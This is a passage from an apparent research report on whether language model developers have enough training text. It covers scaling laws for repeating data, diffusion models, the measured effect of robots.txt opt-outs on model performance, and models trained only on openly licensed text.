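At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. If half the compute went to later stages of training, pretraining would need 13 trillion. Either amount is less than a fifth of the roughly 100 trillion distinct usable tokens on the indexed web.

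Overtraining or a mixture-of-experts design could raise the figure. For mixture-of-experts ("sparse") models, the best number of tokens per active parameter is higher than 20. Nesov assumed 120 for a model that activates an eighth of its parameters, then lowered his guess to 60 after Kaplan's article. The table applies the same formula to each ratio, using active parameters for sparse models.

| Assumption | Tokens per parameter | Text for 10^26 FLOP | Text for 10^27 FLOP |
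|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal, dense | 20 | 18 trillion | 58 trillion |
| Sparse, Nesov's lower guess | 60 | 32 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Dense, fivefold overtraining | 100 | 41 trillion | 129 trillion |
| Sparse, Nesov's higher guess | 120 | 45 trillion | 141 trillion |
| Same ratio as Kimi K2 | 484 | 90 trillion | 284 trillion |

These figures are for tokens processed, so a developer that makes several passes over the same text needs less unique text. The bottom row is an extreme case, because Kimi K2 is a much smaller model, and larger models tend to be less overtrained.

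A typical Claude model of 2026 could therefore have trained on fresh public text without coming near the limit of the indexed web, though it might have come near the limit of what Anthropic could collect. The quality adjustment reduces Common Crawl's 130 trillion tokens to about 26 trillion, fewer than a sparse model trained with 10^26 FLOP would need. Anthropic's own crawler and scanned books add an unknown amount.

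Recent progress has also depended less on new text than the 2024 forecast assumed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) summarises the evidence in Kaplan's article. Three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same pretraining loss (the error in predicting text), but their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities rose from 130 to 133 to 140. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for succeeding, so a forecaster who tracked only pretraining would have missed them.

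Pretraining has not stalled either. Radar Digital also reports an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A severe shortage of text should have slowed that decline, though better algorithms or synthetic data could have hidden a milder shortage.

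An AI company's spending on compute is a poor guide to its demand for text. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Much of that pays for serving customers, experiments and reinforcement learning, none of which requires more web pages.

Text is scarcer relative to need for the largest runs. If GPT-6 Astra is a sparse model and most of its 10^27 FLOP went into pretraining, then at Nesov's ratios it would have processed between 100 and 141 trillion tokens. That is at least as much as all the distinct usable text on the indexed web, and several times what Common Crawl can supply. At those ratios, OpenAI could hardly have relied on unrepeated public text alone.

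## What happens when a model trains on the same text again?

A developer that needs more text than it can collect can train on the same text several times. In experiments, two to four passes improve a model almost as much as training on an equal total amount of fresh text, so a developer can usually make up for a modest loss of data with little effect on the model's performance. Later passes add less, and too many make the model worse. Researchers have found this pattern repeatedly in small models, but their formulas give different estimates of how much repetition a frontier model would tolerate.

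### The four-pass rule

Until 2023 most developers of large language models trained for a single pass over their data, and some researchers advised against repeating text at all. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of repetition by training more than 400 models on subsets of C4. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters, and some trained for as many as 1,500 passes. In one group of runs, they held model size and compute constant and changed only how much of the text was unique. They judged each model by its loss on text kept out of training.

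The largest model in "Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models" had 8.7 billion parameters. One copy was trained for a single pass over 178 billion tokens and another for four passes over 44 billion. The four-pass copy finished with a loss only 0.5% higher. In a separate test with 4.2-billion-parameter models, scores on 19 language tasks did not drop significantly until training went beyond about four passes.

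To predict the effect of any number of passes, the researchers changed the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. They replaced D, the number of training tokens, with D', the amount of fresh text that would have taught the model as much:

D' = U + U·R*(1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is one less than the number of passes. R* is a constant that determines how quickly repeats lose value. The formula follows from assuming that each repeat is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The best fit to 182 of the runs gave R* = 15.4.

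For four passes, R is 3, and the calculation runs as follows:

1. 3/15.4 = 0.195, and 1 − e^(−0.195) = 0.177.
2. 0.177 × 15.4 = 2.73, the value of the three repeats.
3. Adding the first pass gives D' = 3.73U.

A second pass over the same text is worth 97% as much as a pass over fresh text, the fourth 85%, and the sixteenth 39%. Four passes are therefore worth about as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much unique text.

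The same formula gives the number of passes a developer needs after losing text. Suppose a developer planned a single pass but loses 25% of its tokens to opt-outs. The remaining 0.75U must be worth U, so each remaining token must be worth 1.33 tokens seen once. Solving for R gives 0.34, or about 1.3 passes in total. The developer processes almost as many tokens as it had planned, so its computing bill barely changes.

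### When repetition cannot replace lost text

As R grows, D' approaches a ceiling of U(1 + R*), or 16.4 times the unique text. The ceiling is proportional to U, so a developer that loses a quarter of its unique text also has its ceiling lowered by a quarter. The lower ceiling matters a lot to a developer that already repeats its text heavily and hardly at all to one that makes only one or two passes.

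The table shows how many passes a developer needs to get back to the same effective amount of text. The 7.2% loss comes from the strictest legal scenario for 2027.

| Passes before the loss | Passes after losing 7.2% | Passes after losing 25% | Extra compute after losing 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Under 1% |
| 4 | 4.4 | 5.6 | 5% |
| 16 | 18 | 30 | 42% |
| 30 | 40 | No number is enough | – |

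A developer that already makes more than about 21 passes over its data can't recover from a 25% loss by repeating what is left. Few developers of English-language models repeat their data that much, but those working in smaller languages may. Muennighoff and colleagues ran many of their experiments on 100 million unique tokens, which they say is about what remains in Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one multilingual web dataset. At that size, the lowest loss came after roughly 20 to 60 passes, with a model 20 to 60 times larger than the compute-optimal one. Reaching that loss took about 7,000 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass.

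The researchers also tried using computer code to make up for missing text. Replacing up to half of the text with Python did not lower scores on the language tasks. They suggest that a developer could double its data by adding code and then train on the mixture four times, which would give eight times as many training tokens as one pass over the text alone.

### Why too many passes make a model worse

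In the formula, D' never falls, so an extra pass can be useless but not harmful. But real models overfit. They memorise details of their training text that don't help them predict other text, and their loss on new text then starts to rise. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this, for example in models that made 44 passes, and removed such outliers before fitting the formula.

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford University (2025) asked how good a model could become with unlimited compute but only 200 million tokens of text. Adding passes over the text and parameters in the usual way soon stopped helping. A model with 300 million parameters got worse after too many passes, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even at its best number of passes.

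Stronger regularisation, which discourages overfitting, fixed this. The method used was weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step. Developers often set weight decay to 0.1, following earlier recipes, but the best setting for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times higher. With tuned settings, loss fell steadily as the models grew, and the largest model did as well as the standard method would with 2.09 times as much text.

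The team got better results with ensembles, which are groups of models trained separately on the same text, each with different random starting values and a different order of documents. Averaging the models' predictions works better than using any one model, possibly because each picks up different features of the text. An ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each did as well as the standard method would with 3.75 times as much text. The paper's headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many models of infinite size.

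Answering a question with eight models takes eight times as much compute as answering it with one. Distillation avoids most of the extra compute by training a single smaller model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Distillation helped even when the source was a single model no larger than the new one.

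The gains also carried over when the team took an existing small model, Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models, using 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while a single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. The comparison somewhat favours the ensemble, because the 73-billion-token run kept the settings of an earlier project. Reducing the batch size alone (the amount of text processed between updates) had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%.

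These savings are larger than any loss that opt-outs are likely to cause. A developer that gets twice as much out of each token could lose half of its text and do as well as before. But training the 1.4-billion-parameter model took about 1,100 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass, because the model was 140 times the compute-optimal size for 200 million tokens and made eight passes over them. For the example run of 18 trillion tokens, the same multiple comes to 1.1 × 10^29 FLOP, more than half of what Epoch AI projected for the largest runs possible in 2030. A frontier developer in 2026 could not use the full method on all of its text, but it could use it on a small, valuable part.

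### How newer formulas treat repetition

*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, by Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), adds overfitting to the formula directly. Its simplest version is:

L = E + A/N^a + B/(U(1 + R))^b + P·R·N/U

Here repeated tokens count as much as fresh ones, but the last term adds a penalty that grows with the number of repeats and with the size of the model relative to its unique text. P is a constant that depends on the training settings. In a more detailed version, R has an exponent of about 1.7, so each extra pass adds a larger penalty than the one before.

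Lovelace and colleagues recommend larger models and fewer passes than Muennighoff and colleagues did. Lovelace's team tested both formulas on 500 million unique tokens with the same compute. They compared the models on perplexity, another measure of prediction error, where lower is better. Muennighoff's formula called for 950 million parameters and seven passes, and the model reached a perplexity of 19.3. Lovelace's formula called for 2.2 billion parameters and three passes, and the model reached 17.7.

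Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the 2023 study. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken A, B and the other constants from a fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, but these fit their own single-pass runs poorly. With refitted constants, the 2023 formula also favours larger models.

The reanalysis also changes R*, which is 7.8 in the 2026 experiments with ordinary weight decay, 14.0 with strong weight decay, and 23.8 on the 2023 data. The two worked examples barely change. Four passes are worth between 3.5 and 3.8 times the unique text, and a developer that loses 25% of its text still needs about 1.3 passes. However, the ceiling ranges from about 9 to 25 times the unique text. At the low end, a developer already making more than 11 passes could not recover from a 25% loss by repeating the rest more.

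Stronger weight decay cut the penalty P by about 70%, which helps explain the result from Stanford. It also raised the loss of models that made only one pass, so it helps only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to its text. For 250 million unique tokens, it starts to help at 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP according to the fitted law, about 170 times the compute of a compute-optimal single pass. Frontier developers making a few passes are far below that multiple.

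Qin and colleagues keep the 2023 formula but let R* vary:

R* = K·(U/N)^(−0.42)·N^(−0.41)

Repeats lose their value faster in larger models and in models with more unique tokens per parameter. At 20 tokens per parameter, the fitted R*, which is lower when repeats lose value faster, falls from about 19 for a model with 14 million parameters to 4 for one with 600 million, the largest trained. The paper extends this trend and concludes that four passes over the data are right only for models of around 3 billion parameters at that ratio, and that larger models should make fewer.

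A third change concerns the way text and model size interact. In the law of Hoffmann and colleagues, losing a given amount of text raises the loss equally at every model size. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that the cost grows as models get larger, because a small model can't absorb all of its text anyway. They trained five sizes of model on four amounts of text, choosing the best number of passes and the best weight decay each time. Their formula, SoftQ, puts both shortages inside one bracket:

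L = E + (A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1 + a)))^(a/ρ)

In SoftQ, the constant ρ sets how sharply a model shifts from being limited by its parameters to being limited by its text. When fitted to the three smaller datasets, SoftQ predicted results for the largest with a typical error of 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the law of Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.033 for the 2023 repetition law. If SoftQ is right, a shortage of text would hurt the developers of the largest models most.

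### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers usually repeat the parts of a dataset they value, such as encyclopaedias or mathematics, and fill the rest of the run with ordinary web pages. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) at Apple studied this case with more than 2,000 training runs, on models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They mixed a scarce source, such as German text or mathematical web pages, with unlimited general text.

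The scarce text could stand 15 to 20 uses before more repetition made predictions in that subject or language worse. The fresh text around it appears to act as a regulariser. Their formula therefore applies the 2023 discount only to the scarce part:

D_eff = (1 − h)·D + t·D'

D is the total number of training tokens, h is the share of the run given to the scarce source, and D' is the effective amount of scarce text after repetition. The factor t is the value of a scarce token relative to a general one. A separate term increases the loss slightly as h rises.

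This is probably closer to what opt-outs do to a frontier developer than an even loss across all text, because refusals are concentrated in news and other popular sites. A company with a licensed archive of 10 billion tokens could use it 15 times and fill less than 1% of an 18-trillion-token training run. But larger models in the Apple study needed fewer repeats, and Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times seriously damaged a model.

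Sedova and colleagues also compared repetition with looser filtering. They scored web pages for quality and trained on either the top 1%, which was only 26 million tokens, or the rest of the top 10%. After 30 billion training tokens, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with the rest of the top 10%. A developer that loses some of its best sources may therefore do better to train on slightly weaker pages than to repeat the few excellent ones it has left.

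Heavy repetition also creates a legal risk, because it makes a model more likely to memorise passages. OpenAI lost the Munich case over memorised lyrics. A developer that repeats one newspaper's archive 15 times to make up for other newspapers it can't access increases the chance that its model will reproduce articles word for word.

### Do diffusion models get more from old text?

Most language models are autoregressive, which means they predict text from left to right. Masked diffusion models instead learn by filling gaps. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in each passage, and the model predicts them from the words on both sides. The gaps fall in different places on every pass, so the model has new predictions to make even when a passage is repeated.

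In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 diffusion models and 100 autoregressive models on 25 million to 100 million unique tokens, for up to 800 passes. They estimated R* at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with the earlier figure of 15 for autoregressive ones. By the 2023 formula, 100 passes would then be worth as much to a diffusion model as one pass over about 91 times as much unique text. With 100 million tokens, the autoregressive models did best after 50 passes and then began to overfit, while the diffusion models did best after 500.

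Diffusion models can also need more compute, up to 16 times as much as autoregressive models to reach the same loss in single-pass training. They therefore overtake autoregressive models only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful.

Later researchers questioned whether the comparison was fair. Prabhudesai and colleagues had set weight decay to 0.1 for both kinds of model, which the Stanford experiments had shown to be far too low for autoregressive models making many passes. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257-million-parameter models on 100 million tokens:

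| Weight decay | Autoregressive loss | Diffusion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Diffusion's lead disappeared once both models had strong weight decay. The method for measuring a diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit, so the last row doesn't show that diffusion is worse. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) similarly reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with suitable regularisation. It attributes most of diffusion's gain to hiding tokens in the input.

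Hiding tokens still seems to help. Xu and colleagues added it to ordinary autoregressive training by having the model predict each passage twice, once intact and once with random tokens hidden. When combined with strong weight decay, this helped about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, though each step took more compute. For forecasts, it is safest to treat diffusion and regularisation as overlapping ways to get the same gain, since multiplying the data savings reported for each would count much of that gain twice.

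### Can these results be carried to frontier scale?

The model in the example run of 10^26 FLOP has 900 billion parameters, about 100 times as many as the largest model in the 2023 study and over 600 times as many as the largest that any of the 2026 teams used to fit its formula. All of these teams trained dense models, whereas many recent large models are mixtures of experts.

The formulas give very different answers when extended that far. The table shows what each predicts if the developer of the example run makes four passes over its 18 trillion tokens instead of one and keeps the model the same size. For Lovelace and colleagues, the table uses the more detailed version of the formula.

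| Formula | Predicted effect of four passes |
|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues | Worth 3.7 times the unique text |
| Qin and colleagues | Worth 1.2 times the unique text |
| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | Loss rises by 0.11 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | Loss falls by 0.001 |

By the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a rise of 0.11 would be equivalent to losing more than 99% of the compute. The two Lovelace rows differ so much because the penalty grows with model size in the fit with ordinary weight decay, even when the ratio of text to parameters stays the same, but not in the fit with strong weight decay. The exponents were measured on models below about a billion parameters, and small differences between them have very large effects when the fits are extrapolated to 900 billion.

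Some evidence goes against the worst prediction. Galactica, a scientific language model with up to 120 billion parameters, made 4.25 passes over its text, and Muennighoff and colleagues note that its loss on new text kept falling throughout. But its developers didn't train a comparison model on fresh text, so we can't tell from this result how much the repeated passes helped compared with fresh text.

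The formulas are imprecise even for smaller extrapolations. Qin and colleagues fitted their law to models of 14 million and 30 million parameters, then used it to predict the loss of models with up to 600 million. The typical error was about 8% of the loss, much larger than the 0.5% effect of four passes in the 2023 study.

Smaller losses of text are easier to judge, because the developer needs only a fraction of an extra pass. If the example run lost 7.2% of its text, 1.1 passes would make up for it under the formula from Qin and colleagues. The pessimistic version of the formula from Lovelace and colleagues predicts a penalty of about 0.0003, similar to losing 2% or 3% of the compute. All the formulas suggest that repetition could nearly or fully cover the losses in the legal scenarios.

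The formulas disagree about the effect of losing 25% of the text. The 2023 formula predicts that 1.3 passes over the remaining text would make up for the loss fully. According to Qin and colleagues' formula, repetition could never bring the developer above about 92% of its original effective text. The pessimistic Lovelace version predicts a penalty of 0.004, comparable to losing about 30% of the compute. That would be a real setback, but much smaller than one year's growth in training compute.

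The choice of formula also affects estimates of when text runs out, because the figure of 300 trillion effective tokens rests on the assumption that repetition triples the value of usable text. If repetition added only 20% at frontier scale, the figure would be about 120 trillion, and the projected date would be about a year earlier.

### Lower loss is not the same as greater ability

Nearly all of these results measure how well a model predicts text, while forecasts are about what a model can do. Models that predict text better are usually more capable. Qin and colleagues compared models trained on fresh, repeated and paraphrased text, and found that models with the same loss had similar benchmark scores regardless of which kind of text they were trained on. In the Stanford experiments, the best ensemble beat the best model trained by the standard method by an average of 9% on three sets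 of simple science and common-sense questions. The team did not look at these question sets until it had chosen its methods.

The link between perplexity and task performance is weaker when differences in perplexity are small. In one test by Lovelace and colleagues, the model recommended by the 2023 formula had a perplexity of 19.3, compared with 20.4 for the model recommended by Hoffmann and colleagues' law, yet it did slightly worse across 19 language tasks. Xu and colleagues report that hiding tokens raised accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, from 45% to 55%. Guessing gives 50%, so neither model had learned to answer the questions reliably.

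Models this small can't show whether repetition affects the abilities that matter most to forecasters, such as completing long programming tasks. Reinforcement learning can also improve a model without lowering its pretraining loss, so a developer could lose a little prediction accuracy to repeated text and still release a more capable model.

The average can also hide a gap in knowledge. If a newspaper closed its site to crawlers in 2025, training again on its 2022 articles may improve a model's grammar and its memory of that year, but can't teach it what the newspaper reported afterwards.

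## What do models lose when trained only on permitted text?

Small models lose almost nothing on general tests when their developers exclude every website that has opted out, but they lose some specialised knowledge, most clearly in medicine. Larger models might lose more, because they can absorb more of the rare facts that only a few sites publish, but the direct evidence covers only models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

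### The same model with and without refused text

*Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, a paper from EPFL and ETH Zurich, is the most direct test. It measured the data compliance gap, which is the difference in performance between a model trained on all the text and an otherwise identical model trained only on text without opt-outs.

The team started with FineWeb-Edu and checked each site's robots.txt file as of January 2025. If the file barred any of 11 AI crawlers, or all crawlers, they removed the text it covered, including copies that Common Crawl had saved years earlier. This removed the 8% of tokens on which the legal scenarios are based, slightly more than the 7.2% an established developer would lose in the strictest scenario. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each of the full and filtered versions, using 100 billion tokens. For a third model, they also removed text from 1,158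 news publishers, which cut about another 4%.

| Training text | Average of ten tests | Winogrande | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 42.5 | 52.2 | 41.4 |
| Without opted-out sites | 42.8 | 57.5 | 41.1 |
| Without opted-out sites or news | 42.6 | 55.2 | 41.4 |

The first column gives the published averages, although the ten scores listed for the third model actually come to about 42.8.

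The model trained without refused text scored slightly higher, but only because of Winogrande, a test of identifying which of two people or things a sentence refers to, where guessing would score 50%. On the other nine tests, the model trained on everything leads by 0.3 points. Differences this small are probably noise, because each row comes from a single training run. For example, the score on a set of hard science questions fell from 34.1 to 32.8 without the opted-out sites, then rose to 35.1 when news was also removed, even though removing news is unlikely to improve a model's knowledge of science.

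Some of the tests could hardly have shown a loss. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, all three models scored between 20% and 21%, about the same as guessing. The experiment rules out a large loss of general ability in models of this size, but it could have missed a difference of about a percentage point.

The losses were clearer on Pinocchio, a set of factual questions sorted by type. The model trained without refused text did worse on facts from tables and lists, and on false claims that people had written to mislead a model. The researchers suggest that science and medical sites supply many of the structured facts, and that newspaper articles help a model resist falsehoods. They did not test either explanation. Scores did not drop on questions about political claims or facts that change over time, even for the model trained without news.

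### Adding refused text at the end of training

Training every model from scratch is expensive, so the team also tried the cheaper method of taking a model trained only on permitted text and continuing its training in several versions. One version still saw only permitted text, while each of the others also saw refused text from one field, in its natural proportion. This is similar to a developer signing a licence late in training.

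The refused text came from some of the 50 sites that lost the most documents. News sites supplied about 1 billion tokens, maths and science sites 1.4 billion, and medical sites such as WebMD and Healthline 10 billion. The team ran the comparison twice, adding the text once during the last 10 billion of 100 billion training tokens and once during the last 100 billion of 1.7 trillion. Only the medical text had a consistent effect.

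| Test | Total training tokens | Permitted text only | With medical sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 100 billion | 57.4 | 57.0 |
| PubMedQA | 1.7 trillion | 61.4 | 63.0 |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 100 billion | 41.5 | 42.1 |
| Pinocchio, health and science | 1.7 trillion | 44.5 | 46.9 |

PubMedQA consists of questions about biomedical research papers, and adding the medical sites improved scores on it only in the longer run. The gain of 2.4 points on Pinocchio is the largest in the table. Adding maths and science text instead raised the Pinocchio score by 1.1 points, which the researchers treat as noise.

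The medical sites supplied ten times as much text as the news sites, so the result doesn't show that losing a token of medical text reduces performance more than losing a token of news. Even so, the medical sites made up only about 0.2% of a dataset of 4.5 trillion tokens. A gain of 2.4 points from so little text is surprisingly large and may be partly chance.

### Why the measured loss is small

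Text from a closed site is often still available elsewhere. The Swiss team searched both versions of FineWeb-Edu for documents that shared a run of 50 consecutive words or tokens with pages from three sites that refuse AI crawlers.

| Site | Matching documents, all text | Matching documents, opted-out sites removed |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
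| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

The rates in the last column are between 65% and 91% of the original rates. They would be close to zero if nobody else had published the same passages.

The matches have different causes. Some *Times* articles had been reposted on personal blogs that allow crawlers. Medical Xpress republishes other organisations' work, such as an Associated Press report on the first pneumonia cases in Wuhan, so the same text remains available elsewhere. The Stack Exchange matches mostly come from users quoting something that other sites also quote, such as Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", so they don't show that the site's own answers are available elsewhere.

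The rates also don't measure what share of a site's articles has an open copy, because one popular article can produce hundreds of matches and a 50-word quotation may be a small part of a long report. The earlier estimates' assumption that about 10% of refused text has an open copy therefore remains untested.

Sites also report the same facts in different words. The team wrote 1,000 four-option multiple-choice questions about *Times* articles. The model trained on everything answered 28.9% correctly, and the model trained without refused text answered 27.5%. A model of the same size trained on 1.7 trillion permitted tokens scored 30.2%. It apparently learned at least as much about the newspaper's reporting from more training on other sites' text as the first model had learned from the newspaper itself.

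The experiment's design also keeps the gap small. Both models in the main comparison were trained on 100 billion tokens, far fewer than either version of the dataset contained, so neither ran short of text. The comparison therefore measures the effect of losing particular sources, not of having too little text overall. A developer can partly make up for an overall shortage by training on the same text more than once.

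### Why the gap could grow

Model size is one reason. The Swiss researchers warn that a model with 1.5 billion parameters may be too small to memorise much of what the excluded sites contain, so it loses less without them.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) deliberately removed medical text from FineWeb-Edu and found that larger models lost more medical capability. They were testing whether developers could keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, and used medicine as a harmless stand-in. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. After they removed whole medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Scores in other subjects did not noticeably drop.

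The factor of 30 shows how a test on small models can understate a loss of specialised knowledge. It does not estimate the data compliance gap, because opt-outs leave most medical text in place. The Swiss results are mixed on whether such tests understate the loss. The benefit of the medical sites grew with longer training, but the team reports that the gap across Pinocchio as a whole became less prominent.

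Models trained only on permitted text may lose more rare facts than common ones. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised a set of short questions about obscure facts that models must answer without searching the web. It dropped questions whose source pages belonged to publishers that had used opt-out controls from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, out of respect for those publishers' choices. This removed 809 of 2,664 questions, or 30.4%, although opt-outs covered only 8% of FineWeb-Edu's tokens. The comparison is rough, because other sites may hold the same answers.

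Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have learned those answers anyway. It scored 54.4 with the removed questions and 55.0 without them, which implies a score of roughly 53 on the removed questions. If opt-outs had kept those facts out of its training, removing the questions should have raised its score much more. Google may have collected the pages before their publishers opted out, or found the facts on other sites.

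The gap could also widen if the small sites that now supply copies of publishers' articles begin to opt out. When the Swiss team removed 1,158 news publishers, the blogs that had reposted their articles stayed in the dataset. Those blogs could disappear quickly if a blogging service opted its users out by default, as the shop platform Shoptet did.

For forecasts, the experiment's biggest omission is probably a test of reasoning. The team added back maths and science sites, including Stack Exchange and MathWorks, but their only science test, SciQ, mostly checks recall. The results therefore don't show whether losing such sites makes a model worse at mathematics or programming.

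### Apertus, a large model that respects opt-outs

Several of the same researchers helped build Apertus, which applies opt-outs at a much larger scale. Its 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions were each trained on 15 trillion tokens. According to *Apertus*, the developers checked the million English and million non-English domains that contributed the most text to two large web datasets. They applied each site's January 2025 robots.txt file to all text collected from that site since 2013, and kept text from sites whose file they couldn't retrieve. This removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages.

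The table compares Apertus with models from 2024 and 2025, all before any chatbot training. The first column of scores is an average of six tests of language and common sense.

| Model | Language understanding | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 65.8 | 61.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Apertus 70B | 67.5 | 65.2 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 67.7 | 71.9 |
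| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3 | 75.9 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 69.8 | 83.3 |

The smaller Apertus is close to Llama on both measures, while the larger one trails Llama by almost 11 points on MMLU. The models differ in too many other ways to conclude from this that training only on permitted text hurts larger models more. About 40% of Apertus's training text is not in English, and its developers used a training method that skips some tokens so that the model can't memorise passages word for word.

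A likelier cause for part of the gap emerged a year later. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the 70-billion-parameter model's learning rate, which sets how far each training step adjusts the model, was probably too low. Doubling it gave better results.

Apertus 1.5 also shows how much other training choices matter. The developers kept the opt-out rule and continued training, with about 4 trillion more tokens for the smaller model and 2 trillion for the larger. They added images and audio, and changed the text to include more mathematics, more code and some synthetic data. The smaller model's average on reasoning, mathematics and coding tests rose from 34.0 to 53.1. It now scores above Llama 3.1 8B (45.5) and just below Olmo 3 7B (54.8), but far below Qwen3.5 9B (71.9). The 19-point gain is many times larger than any effect the controlled experiments found.

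How a developer treats sites with no stated preference on data use can matter more than how it treats sites that opt out. For one dataset of web pages with images, excluding known opt-outs removed about 2% of the data, while keeping only domains in the team's robots.txt database would have removed about 96%.

### Models trained on openly licensed text

Some developers go further and use only text whose owners have given permission or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text for *The Common Pile v0.1* from 30 sources, including research papers, patents, court decisions, old books and computer code. They excluded text under licences that forbid commercial use and text generated by models trained on unlicensed material.

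Their collection includes text from Stack Exchange, one of the sites the Swiss team had removed. The text came from a bulk download on the Internet Archive, and the site's users publish under a licence that allows reuse. A ban on crawlers therefore doesn't always put text off limits.

To compare the quality of the text itself, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets. FineWeb, a dataset of ordinary web pages, gave the best results on most tests. The openly licensed text did best on MMLU and school science questions but significantly worse on everyday common sense. The researchers point out that this text contains few personal blogs, hobby pages or sports reports.

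They then trained two versions of Comma, a larger model with 7 billion parameters. The version trained on 1 trillion tokens beat older models of the same size and training budget, such as the first Llama, on more than half of the tests and was especially strong at coding. The version trained on 2 trillion tokens was competitive with Llama 2 7B, even though its training data included some sources up to 16 times. Both scored well below Qwen3 8B on most tests, but Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens.

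Openly licensed datasets also vary in quality, so licensing alone is a poor predictor of how good a model will be. *MixtureVitae* (2025) describes one such dataset that brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model close to the results of ordinary web datasets after 300 billion tokens. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) found that its average matched FineWeb-Edu's almost entirely because of MMLU and CommonsenseQA, two tests on which training on instruction-like text helps. On the other nine tests, FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59. In the same comparison, Comma's dataset ranked above Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, but below the leading web datasets.

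The successors from 2026 are mostly small:

- TinyComma has 1.8 billion parameters and trained on about 170 billion tokens from the Common Pile. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) reports that it beat other openly licensed models of similar size but trailed Comma and models trained on unlicensed text.
- *Mimir* (2026) describes two models with under 2 billion parameters that reason and follow instructions well in English and Danish. Their factual knowledge is limited, which the paper links to their size.
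- GPT-NL, a Dutch model, combines open text with material licensed specially for it. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) covers only the open part and gives no test scores for the model.

None of these projects measures the effect of opt-outs, because an openly licensed dataset leaves out almost everything on the web, including the large majority of sites that have never objected. Comma's weak results on common-sense tasks show what a developer would lose if the law required permission for every work, as the strictest copyright systems do.

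### What happens to knowledge of recent events

The Swiss experiments removed each site's whole history, whereas a developer that keeps its old copies loses mainly text about recent events.

The team tested their models on Reuters-QA, which draws on Reuters articles from 2021 onwards, and found no benefit from adding refused news sites at the end of the longer run. The score went from 65.1 to 64.6. This result provides little evidence about a model's knowledge of new events, because Reuters was not among the ten news sites added and other sites had had years to repeat the events in question. A report from last week may exist in only a few places.

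A chatbot can make up for some of this loss by looking up pages when a user asks a question. The Swiss team's questions about the *New York Times* give a rough idea of how much this could help. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, answered 91.7% correctly from memory and 99.0% when given the relevant article, eliminating nearly nine tenths of its errors. For events after a model's training ended, its score from memory would probably be much lower, and the article would help more.

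Those numbers are close to a best case, because DeepSeek-R1 had written the questions itself and the researchers gave it the right article. A chatbot has to find the article and get access to it. Access is often easier to get for this than for training, because fewer sites block page fetchers than block training crawlers. If a newspaper blocks both, the chatbot has to rely on other outlets' accounts.

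Looking up pages also works better for finding a single fact than for replacing broad familiarity with a subject. A model can read the manual for a new programming tool, but one trained on thousands of examples of the tool in use would probably work faster and make fewer mistakes.

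## Can synthetic data replace the closed text?

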